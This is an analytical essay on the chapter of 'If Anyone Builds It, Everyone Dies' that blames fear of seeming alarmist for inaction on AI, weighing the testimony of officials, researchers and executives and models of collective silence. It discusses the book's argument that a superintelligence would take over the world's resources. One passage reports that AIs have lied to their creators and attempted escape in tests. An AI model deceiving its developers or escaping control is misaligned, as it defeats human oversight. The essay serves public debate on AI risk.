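# The claim in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" that fear of sounding alarmist holds back action on AI

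## What the chapter argues

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence for about two decades. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their reasoning starts from how engineers make these systems. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until useful outputs appear, and nobody designs the aims that the finished system will have. A system with strange aims and far more ability than people would put the world's resources to its own uses. Yudkowsky and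 Soares also discuss how people who worry about AI talk, and one can accept their views on that while rejecting this whole argument.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international ban on building superintelligence. According to SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter study guide of the same name, treaty powers would gather all hardware capable of training stronger AIs into sites monitored by their observers. The limit for unmonitored hardware would be low, perhaps eight advanced chips of the 2024 generation, and publishing research on more efficient AI techniques would become a crime. If a country refused to join and built a datacenter to train stronger AIs, the other powers would try to destroy it by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional strikes, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. No official can bring this about alone, and the plan does not ask any country to stop by itself.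 It needs many governments to admit, at roughly the same time, that the technology frightens them, so it matters a good deal whether the people who are frightened will say so.

Chapter 12, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", is about why the world has not reacted. The title refers to reticence, which here means saying less in public about the danger than one believes, for fear of being thought alarmist. Yudkowsky told the Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti, in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025): "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist." The chapter covers a good deal more than reticence, though.

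### The chapter's examples

The chapter opens with Thomas Midgley Jr., who worked at General Motors. Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* reports that in December 1921 he announced that traces of lead in gasoline would stop engine knock, the premature ignition that wastes power and damages engines. Lead was already a notorious poison. According to SuperSummary's account of the chapter, scientists of the 1920s knew that it attacked the nervous system and New Jersey briefly banned production, but the industry replied that nobody had conclusively demonstrated harm and that the benefits justified some risk. Lead exposure went on to lower children's measured IQ by about 7.4 points and contribute to crime and violence. Midgley came down with lead poisoning twice. The India's World review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that he took a vacation to recover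 and then went back to promoting lead as safe. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story to show that a harm specialists can foresee may continue for decades while the people closest to it play it down.

They then turn to AI, and to three public figures whose words they find too mild. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this figure assumes humanity will coordinate against the danger, so it sounds more reassuring than it is. Their complaint is about how listeners interpret the figure, and is no reason to think that Ord believes anything worse than he says.

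Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner whose research underlies modern AI, is a better example. He has said that he personally puts the risk above 50 per cent, but in public he usually says "at least 10", explaining that other experts think it is lower. That is not quite the reason in the chapter's title. In 2024 he described 10 to 20 per cent as the figure that takes everybody's opinion into account, and a careful forecaster might well move toward colleagues' estimates without fear of looking foolish. Still, a listener who hears only the lower figure does not learn Hinton's independent estimate.

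The chapter's title comes from Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through superintelligence. He read out a statement by hundreds of AI experts that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he added that people did not need to lose sleep over it "right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

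Yudkowsky and Soares count this as playing the danger down, but the full speech is more ambiguous. Sunak promised more than once to be honest about the risks. On the same day, his government published its own analysis of them, including an assessment by the intelligence services. He also announced an AI Safety Institute and a summit for the following week, though he declined to rush into regulation. He told the audience that he thought a loss of control very unlikely. The transcript doesn't show whether that was his real opinion or whether he privately thought it likely and said "I don't want to be alarmist" out of reticence.

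Yudkowsky and Soares then give Chernobyl and the *Titanic* as examples of what they regard as a standard template for disaster. Soviet officials refused to believe that the reactor had exploded even as they stood near radioactive debris. On the *Titanic*, John Jacob Astor and others ridiculed getting into the lifeboats, and someone told a Mrs. J. Stuart White that she would need a pass to come back aboard. When authority figures insist that a disaster is not allowed to happen, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "human beings have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun". That sentence is about belief, and as far as the stories go, neither the officials nor the passengers were hiding any fear. The examples do suggest how one person's reassurance can lead to another's disbelief, since passengers take their cue from the crew.

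A list of ignored warnings is also easy to assemble after the fact. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) counters with a list of predicted catastrophes that didn't happen: Malthus's population collapse, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own past claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. (Y2K is a weak example, because programmers spent years fixing the bug.) The reviewer grants that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. But the objection weakens the chapter's use of history, and it suggests that a sensible official might hesitate for a reason other than cowardice, because people who predict catastrophe are often wrong.

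The rest of the chapter is mostly about incentives. If one company stops, its rivals carry on. Many of those involved hope for cures, abundance and the settlement of the galaxy, as Yudkowsky did when he founded MIRI in 2000, before he came to see how hard the problem was. The authors cite Upton Sinclair's remark that people are slow to understand something they are paid not to understand, and they offer Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, as proof that some people can overcome such pressure. They say most of the public either has not heard of the danger or feels unable to judge between experts who disagree. They compare the race to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung multiplies the climbers' wealth and one rung, nobody knows which, sets off an explosion that kills everyone. They think even the international research collaboration that the head of Google DeepMind proposed at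 the 2025 World Economic Forum would not help if its members kept climbing.

The chapter's examples of understatement are all public statements. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Chapter 12* is consistent with this, since it lists how policymakers are "currently talking (or not)" about the problem among the printed chapter's topics. Accounts of officials speaking more candidly in private appear outside chapter 12. In chapter 14, Yudkowsky and Soares report that a surprising number of elected officials have told them that they see the danger but cannot say so for fear of the repercussions. Soares's story of a dinner at which an elected official voiced far darker fears than the worried guests around him appears in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a June 2025 essay on MIRI's site, and again in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online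 supplement.

### The argument in four premises

The four premises below reconstruct Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about reticence from chapter 12, chapter 14, the essay and the supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares do not set the argument out in steps, so the numbering and wording are this report's.

1. Many informed people, among them officials and researchers, privately fear a catastrophe from superintelligence.
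2. They say less than this in public because they expect to be thought alarmist.
3. Their silence keeps other people from acting.
4. Plain speech, which means naming the danger one believes in, in plain words, would be well received and would start to change this.

Chapter 12 mainly supports premise 1, through the example of Hinton, and gives some support to premise 2, through Sunak's choice of words. Both premises rely heavily on the officials in chapter 14, who did say they kept quiet because they feared the consequences. Support for premise 3 also comes mainly from chapter 14, which suggests that treaties could become politically possible if enough people acknowledged the danger. The chapter also raises the possibility that decision-makers who do not want to die each think they are alone in worrying, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

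The fullest case for premise 4 is in the supplement, where Soares reports that honest and direct conversation about superintelligence gets a "far better reception" than attempts to steer politicians toward safer topics such as deepfakes. The book also cites a 2023 survey in which 69 per cent of American voters wanted AI regulated as a dangerous and powerful technology, and a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of British voters supported laws against creating superintelligence. Yudkowsky was more guarded when he spoke to Albergotti. He allowed that some people might be turned off, but argued that someone has to say what is happening "and then see how the world responds". That is a reason to speak even if the reception is bad, and Yudkowsky promises much less about the reception than Soares does.

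Any of the four claims could be false even if the others are true. Officials might say little about superintelligence because they aren't very worried about it. Or they might be worried but keep quiet because of their employer, as Hinton's departure from Google suggests some researchers do, in which case a better reception for alarming statements wouldn't free them to speak. The AI race might also continue even if everyone spoke up.

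### Reticence, denial and incentive

Reticent people don't say what they believe, whereas people in denial do, like the passenger who jokes about the lifeboats and thinks the ship will float. Incentives can produce either reticence or denial. Sinclair's remark is about understanding, so it describes a salary shaping what a person believes, which results in sincere denial. But a salary can also lead someone who sees the danger to keep quiet, or keep an engineer working on a system he openly calls dangerous.

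Distinguishing these causes is useful because they need different remedies. An official who fears looking foolish may speak up once respected colleagues have done so. An optimist needs better evidence. A company that fears its rivals needs a rule that binds them too, and its chief executive cannot create one just by speaking candidly.

Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, assessed chapter 12. Its commentators felt unqualified to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but felt able to judge claims about why people underestimate threats, and they largely agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on those. They find two main causes in the chapter: incentives (riches, glory and the pleasure of solving a hard puzzle) and optimism bias, the habit of overrating the odds of a good outcome. They add that tangible things sway people more than abstract ones. A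 researcher can easily picture a lost job or a rival's triumph, but can hardly picture a takeover by a machine that does not exist yet. They also list sunk costs and the fear of missing out, which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni considers the strongest motive.

The commentary cites the chapter by its title but does not list fear of seeming alarmist among these causes. An omission by one set of readers is weak evidence, but it fits the chapter, which spends far more space on incentives and disbelief than on reticence. The commentators also start from a puzzle that poses a problem for the claim that silence prevents action (premise 3). They observe that many leading figures in the AI industry signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on AI development but were going ahead at full speed not long afterwards, so silence cannot explain why they continued.

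Yudkowsky and Soares offer further explanations in the online supplement. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* names the major impediment as "getting them to understand it". *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* reports an AI policy adviser's impression, from June 2025, that Congress, with some exceptions, did not believe the companies' own statements that they were working on superintelligence. It adds that just about everyone in power seems to expect somebody else to solve the problem. Legislators who don't believe that anyone is building superintelligence are not hiding a fear of it. Plain speech might still inform them, but that reason for it would hold even if nobody in Washington were hiding their fears.

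Midgley fits the chapter's title worst of all. He insisted that lead was safe while it was poisoning him. The charitable reading is that he was in denial, and believed this partly because it suited his career. The harsher reading is that he knew better and was protecting the product. Others around him certainly concealed the danger. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* recounts that after a 1924 disaster killed six workers at a Standard Oil plant making the additive, a company spokesman advised reporters that "Nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". On neither reading did Midgley keep quiet about his fears to avoid looking alarmist, so his story does not illustrate premise 2.

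It may even count against premise 3, because other people did speak. By the spring of 1925 newspapers were covering leaded gasoline in depth, as a contest between public health and industrial progress. The *New York World* asked both Midgley and Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on gas warfare who opposed the fuel, whether it would poison people. According to Sutton, the campaign against leaded gasoline lasted almost as long as the hundred years the fuel was around. Its opponents spoke plainly, but they faced companies with a product to sell and a demand for conclusive proof. A warning from Midgley himself might have counted for more than any of theirs, but he had none to give if he believed what he said about lead.

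## The testimony that people fear more than they say

Midgley may have believed what he said about lead, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that many people around AI believe something worse than they are willing to say. To make their case, they need evidence both that these people say less in public than they believe and that they do so for fear of seeming alarmist. Most of the testimony is about the first point, and very little is about the second.

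### Officials

Soares's most detailed story is about a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official he does not name. In his essay on MIRI's site, he recalls encouraging the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The strongest concern any of them raised was that future systems might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied by describing a fear of "recursive self-improvement and superintelligence wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems.) In the comments under the essay, Soares adds that the guests told him afterwards they had been surprised, and that they have been franker at later meetings.

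If Soares is right about what the guests believed, they were the ones holding back, because they feared superintelligence but talked about Iran. The official spoke openly about the danger, and would count as reticent only if the official's public statements were milder. Soares does not tell his readers whether they were, and he is not free to share all the details of such dinners.

Some people have suggested to Soares that elected officials just tell supporters what they want to hear. The story is some evidence against this, because the official went far beyond anything the guests had said. But an official who knew who Soares was would not have needed a hint from the guests to know what he wanted to hear. In the book's supplement, Soares tells a similar story with AI-assisted terrorists in place of Iran, and speaks of "dinners" rather than one dinner. These may be separate evenings, or he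 may be remembering one of them loosely, and nobody else can check because he gives no names.

The members of Congress who read the book early are a closer fit. By June 2025 some had praised it in private, but none of those would endorse it in public. But people often praise books they only half agree with. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote in his endorsement that he doubted AI was on course to cause human extinction. He allowed that his doubt might be a failure of imagination, and he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. A senator with the same opinion could tell Soares that the book was important and still not want to be quoted on the cover of a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

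Soares relies more on the endorsements, which anyone can read. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and the seventh had no time, which Soares admits may have been a polite way of declining. He also reports that cold emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Almost everyone he and Yudkowsky could reach through a loose personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, responded well. But their table of whom they had asked "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out an overall rate.

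A commenter who sided with the book replied that endorsements like these would be surprising even if the authors had picked only the best. That may be true, but people who endorse the book in public are not hiding their fear, so the endorsements are better evidence about how people receive plain speech (premise 4) than about reticence. However, the six security professionals whose endorsements appear in the supplement had all left the government posts listed there, while the serving members of Congress kept their praise private. This fits premise 2, since it may be easier to say such things after leaving office.

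The campaign group ControlAI has a larger sample of officials, and its experience suggests that many were silent about superintelligence because they had hardly thought about it, not because they were concealing a fear of it. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meeting British parliamentarians on the group's behalf between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech. They had few staff and little time to read about it. One staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

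Even so, one in three of the lawmakers agreed to support a public statement that mentions extinction. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that when ControlAI first showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all predicted, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it, and Fortune (2026) put the number above 125 in July. The first ten or so were the hardest to win over, because early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and new names came more easily.

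ControlAI found some worry about appearances among lawmakers, but mostly unfamiliarity with the issue. The prediction about the word "extinction" and the hesitation of the first supporters suggest that lawmakers worried about how a public stance would look. But García Martínez does not describe lawmakers who already feared superintelligence before the briefing and had kept quiet. A signature is also weaker evidence of fear than it may seem, because the statement attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives. The lawmaker who signs vouches directly only for milder claims, such as that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. ControlAI also helped with some of what lawmakers later said. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), Lord Fairfax thanked the group for its support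 in preparing his speech on superintelligence.

García Martínez judges lawmakers' reactions by what they do, such as supporting the campaign or offering an introduction, because they are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. By that standard, the private praise from Congress counts for little.

The officials in chapter 14, who told Yudkowsky and Soares that they could not speak for fear of the repercussions, remain the most direct evidence for premise 2. But American politicians have more to fear than ridicule. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two political committees before the 2026 midterm elections, to unseat politicians who seemed insufficiently supportive of AI development. That money came after the conversations in the book, but it shows that politicians can face repercussions unrelated to looking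 foolish. Some American politicians have nevertheless spoken publicly, and Yudkowsky and Soares collect statements by them in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One statement, from the summer of 2025, calls superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now".

### Researchers and advocates

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two leading academic AI conferences. Of those who answered, 48 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". This supports premise 1 for researchers without relying on accounts of private conversations, but it does not show whether the same people say less to journalists.

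Hinton is unusual because he described a gap between his own estimate of the risk and what he says publicly. In 2024 he explained why he kept his figure of more than 50 per cent to himself: "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." Yudkowsky and Soares print the figure in the supplement but omit this reason, which is the part that bears on premise 2.

Deference to colleagues could produce the lower figure. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 50 per cent, and four colleagues whose judgement he trusts as much as his own each put it at 5 per cent. The average of the five estimates is 14 per cent. If he tells a reporter "14 per cent", he is giving his real opinion, and 50 per cent is what he would think if he didn't know his colleagues' estimates. If Hinton does this, his lower figure is sincere and he isn't holding back.

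Hinton's wording leaves some room for doubt. "I don't say that" is an odd way to describe a number one has given up, and the only people he mentions are those who think the risk is lower. But he knew that some people think it is higher, because earlier in the same recording he put Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at 99.999 per cent, a figure that Yudkowsky and Soares reject as far too high. And a man who was afraid of seeming alarmist would hardly have left Google to warn the public, or offered a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe as the moderate estimate. The evidence for fear is thin, and if the only choice were between fear and deference, I would call it deference. Either way, the lower number is the one that gets repeated. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent and does not mention the higher one.

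*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), published two years before the book, fits premise 2 more closely. In it, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI company Conjecture, accused the AI safety community of hiding its views. They had discussed pauses and moratoriums with safety advocates, investors, business peers and politicians, and wrote that too many of them described the same tactic. These people thought it would be best to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human across the board) but considered that infeasible. They expected that if they called for a stop, others would take them less seriously on feasible proposals, so they kept the belief to themselves while avoiding outright falsehoods.

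Leahy and Alfour call this lying. They also write that many leaders of AI companies will say in private that progress should stop, but won't say so in public because that would hurt their ability to race each other. This competitive motive differs from the advocates' motive, which is close to the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter title.

Leahy and Alfour rely on private conversations with people they mostly do not name. They singled out Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, for "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views about the dangers, and that he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. The record supports him on the dangers. In 2023 he gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would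 irreversibly mess up its future in that time. His colleague Eric Neyman reported that ControlAI was driving a truck around Parliament Square in London with a video of Christiano giving similar estimates. ControlAI's director at the time also worked at Conjecture, so Leahy and Alfour's testimony is not fully independent of García Martínez's.

The real complaint was that Christiano had not called for an immediate stop. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, doubted that Christiano and the others were hiding a wish for one. He replied that many of them thought policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 per cent, and that they also found it hard to explain briefly which kind of pause would help. (Greenblatt disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups being criticised.) If he is right, their moderate proposals were sincere. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added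 that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference.

A couple of people have admitted to holding back their views. In a follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour quotes an unnamed critic who told him, "I plan to keep continuing to not state my most relevant opinions in public." A commenter on Soares's essay described safety advocates who wish AI development would stop but give outsiders the impression that they think a stop would be naive. Another commenter admitted to sometimes making this mistake and resolved to express the wish for a stop more often. The explanation in that exchange was a worry about promoting a harmful kind of stop, which is a disagreement about policy rather than a fear for one's reputation.

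People who speak plainly are sometimes called alarmist. When Leahy and Alfour later appeared before a Canadian parliamentary committee, the MP Luc Thériault called their presentations "quite compelling" but then put it to them that some people would call this "alarmist rhetoric", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He was courteous, but an adviser who heard the exchange might well decide to talk about a less alarming subject, such as deepfakes.

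### Executives who name high figures

Some of the most prominent people in the AI industry have named frightening numbers for years, which would be strange if a fear of seeming alarmist kept people quiet. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg put the chance in the year after something like human-level AI arrived at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," but added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has given a figure as high as 20 per cent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80 per cent.

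Yudkowsky and Soares discuss such figures in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page of the supplement. They argue that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect can differ. They cite Sam Altman, who said before co-founding OpenAI that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They doubt that anyone picturing the deaths of his own friends would say this in that tone.

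This only half answers the objection. It shows that an executive who says 25 per cent may not have said everything he believes. But Yudkowsky and Soares guess that many of these people feel less fear than they express. They suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders by calling AI a world-ending issue, which would have been a reason to voice fear rather than hide it. Elsewhere on the page, though, they compare a figure like 20 per cent to the words of a contractor who cannot deny a risk but doesn't want to worry people. An executive's figure might therefore overstate or understate his fear, so it is hard to see how it could count for or against premise 2.

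In 2015, before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky and Soares were saying in earnest that they expected superintelligence to destroy the world. They got baffled looks of a kind that, in their view, many people dread more than dying. They say the subject is now mainstream, at least in tech circles. By their account, then, a researcher had good reason to fear ridicule in 2015 and has rather less reason today.

### Alarm as marketing

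A more cynical objection reverses premise 2, holding that executives express more fear in public than they feel in private because talk of extinction makes their products sound powerful. Some British parliamentarians raised this objection with García Martínez, who answered that scientists without such a financial interest were giving the same warning, and that some company employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to speak out. The suspicion returned in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent. Axios reported that many people saw the statement as either a blunder or "fear marketing" a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

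In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers with no corporate incentive, themselves included, were giving these warnings years before the companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that starting it seemed foolish. They also point to people outside the industry, such as Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In 2023 she put the chance that AI kills everyone at perhaps 15 per cent, and presented this as the optimistic view.

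"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" adds that the companies often play the danger down. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as areas of concern, but left out that threat. Both statements are on record, but the motive for the omission is harder to establish. The statements were eight years apart, and Altman was not hiding the idea from everyone, since he signed a public statement about extinction risk in 2023. A company that may soon face regulation also has a commercial reason to keep legislators talking about disinformation.

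Altman's choice of words counts against the marketing theory, since a man who sells by frightening people passed up a chance to frighten a large audience. It is also a problem for Soares, because if an executive adjusts what he says to a congressional committee, an elected official may do the same at a dinner with people who fear superintelligence.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, gave the same Canadian committee a similar reply in early 2026. According to the House of Commons transcript, he said he was already concerned about extinction when he went to study the subject after 2012. In the exchange published on openparliament.ca, he called the idea of a "corporate PR stunt" demonstrably false, because these concerns go back decades and he had been in the field longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed.

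The concern is too old for the companies to have invented it. That does not prove that any particular executive is sincere today, and Krueger conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. He thought the main explanation was desperation. In his view, the executives see that they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want someone to step in and defuse the race, but they generally do not believe that anyone can. If Krueger is right, these executives have already admitted that they are afraid, and they carry on because they expect everyone else to do the same.

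## How individual silence could block collective action

The executives Krueger described admit they are afraid and keep building anyway, so open fear does not always lead to action. Premise 3 is about people who hide their fear. Their silence can hold back action only if it changes what other people believe or do. Yudkowsky described one way this could happen in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

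### The smoke-filled room

The essay rests on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke began to enter the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors told to ignore it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

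If three students each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, all three would fail to report it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). At least one would therefore report it in about 98 per cent of groups. In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight real groups, or 38 per cent.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to look calm while watching the others, who look calm for the same reason. He points out that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, but people are more willing to leave when they hear an alarm because they know that everyone else has heard it and that they won't look foolish. In 2017 he argued that people should not wait for an equivalent signal about AI, mainly in response to researchers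 who thought it was too early to work on AI safety and assumed that some later event would make it clear when to start.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares recall people arguing, around 2010, that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and the response was "more or less, a collective shrug". The reasons they give, which do not include embarrassment, are that the incidents happened in contrived laboratory settings and only some of the time, and that the AIs may just have been playing a role. People who shrugged may therefore have found the evidence unconvincing.

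### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who has helped run large surveys of machine learning researchers, agreed that people underreact to danger when they are around others but doubted much of the rest of the argument. One reason was that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals even though they could see the smoke and hear the alarm.

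Grace also thinks that groups usually come to take a danger seriously gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried as people talk. She found no single alarm behind the concern about the ozone layer or early genetic engineering. In both cases a few people worried first and others joined them. In her view, embarrassment slows society's response but does not stop it. That weakens premise 3, though a delay could still be disastrous if superintelligence arrives soon. Grace is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that collective action on it will come too late.

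Grace also doubts whether fear of looking afraid is what holds people back. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, each participant heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure. Those who believed they were the only witness were much more likely to help than those who thought four others were listening. The witnesses could not see one another, so embarrassment explains this difference poorly. She says she would find it hard to walk out on a roomful of people filling out questionnaires even if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. She suspects that people are generally reluctant to stand out, and that there is somewhat more pressure against showing fear than in favour of it.

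The students who stayed in the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire, and they did not describe hiding any fear. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been fooling themselves, but Darley and Latané preferred the simpler explanation that people fail to see something as dangerous when those around them seem relaxed.

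This reading helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case because, if it is right, silence can hold back even people who have no hidden fear. A legislative aide who notices that senior officials seem unworried about superintelligence may reasonably conclude that there is little to worry about. If some of those officials are only acting calm, their silence has misled the aide, who will sincerely say that the danger is remote.

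### Hidden views and mistaken ones

Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with preference falsification. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group hold a view, but each wrongly thinks that most of the others do not. Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means stating a view other than one's real one because of social pressure. The two often occur together, because if enough people misstate their views, everyone will misjudge what the group thinks. Macy and Evtushenko note in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020) that scholars have used both ideas to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union were so surprising.

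Misjudging colleagues' views and hiding one's own can also occur separately. A senator who fears superintelligence but has never discussed it with colleagues may wrongly assume that they find the idea silly, without having misled anybody. Another senator may know that half the chamber is worried and still tell reporters that AI is under control, because a donor would object to anything else. A secret ballot of the Senate would correct the first senator's mistake, but the second would learn nothing from it.

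Chapter 14 of the book describes officials who kept their views to themselves because they feared repercussions, and Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility that each of them also feels alone in worrying. They do not report any measurement of what officials believe about their colleagues. Finding out that their colleagues agree would solve the problem if officials fear their colleagues' scorn, but if they fear a well-funded opponent at the next election, it would help only to the extent that speaking out together protects them.

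### Ten lawmakers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined a hundred people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Whether a riot breaks out can depend heavily on these thresholds. The same reasoning applies to speaking out. Yudkowsky and Soares do not use this model, and the ten lawmakers below are invented, so the example illustrates premise 3 but is not evidence for it.

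Suppose ten lawmakers all privately fear superintelligence, and their speaking thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The lawmaker with a threshold of 0 speaks first. That is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to speak, two speakers are enough for the next, and eventually all ten have spoken.

If the lawmaker with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other thresholds stayed the same, the first lawmaker would still speak. Nobody would follow, because each of the others would be waiting for at least two people to speak. All ten would be as frightened as before, and the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers would fall from ten to one. A newspaper would probably report widespread alarm in the first group but treat the lone speaker in the second as a crank among sensible colleagues.

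Let F(n) be the number of lawmakers whose threshold is n or lower. If n lawmakers have spoken so far, F(n) will have spoken at the next step, and the process stops when F(n) equals n. F(1) is 2 in the first group, so the process continues, and 1 in the second, so it stops. But F(2) is 3 in both groups. The second group is the best case for plain speech, because if any one of its nine silent lawmakers spoke up for some unrelated reason, the other eight would follow.

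Macy and Evtushenko give a more extreme example, in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Ten lawmakers with this threshold would all stay silent, because each would need one other person to speak first.

Real people do not always follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups whose members usually did, but sometimes joined too early or failed to join when they should have. Even with an average error rate of about 3 per cent, the extreme sensitivity to one missing person largely disappeared. Groups without anyone willing to go first sometimes got started by accident, and these effects were stronger in larger groups. One slightly reluctant member is therefore unlikely to keep a legislature of several hundred silent for years. Long silence in a body that size probably means that most thresholds are high or that few members are very worried.

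An observer cannot tell from the silence alone which of these is true. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and this applies equally to reading silence as hidden fear and to reading it as calm. ControlAI's campaign among British parliamentarians looks like a threshold process, since names came more easily as the list grew. But supporters also made introductions, which would have helped even if nobody had been counting names.

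### Common knowledge and the 2023 statement

Thresholds work only if people can see who has spoken. Suppose each of the ten lawmakers receives a confidential letter revealing that all ten fear superintelligence. Each now knows what the others think, but not that the others have received the letter. A lawmaker could still expect colleagues to laugh at whoever speaks first, because each colleague may expect the others to laugh. If the Speaker reads the letter aloud, that worry goes away. The lawmakers' fear of superintelligence is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

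Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this idea in the book's last chapter. They imagine people waking up one morning believing in the danger only a quarter as strongly as the authors do, in a world where "everyone knew everyone else believed it". They write that these people would walk into the street and shut the datacenters down.

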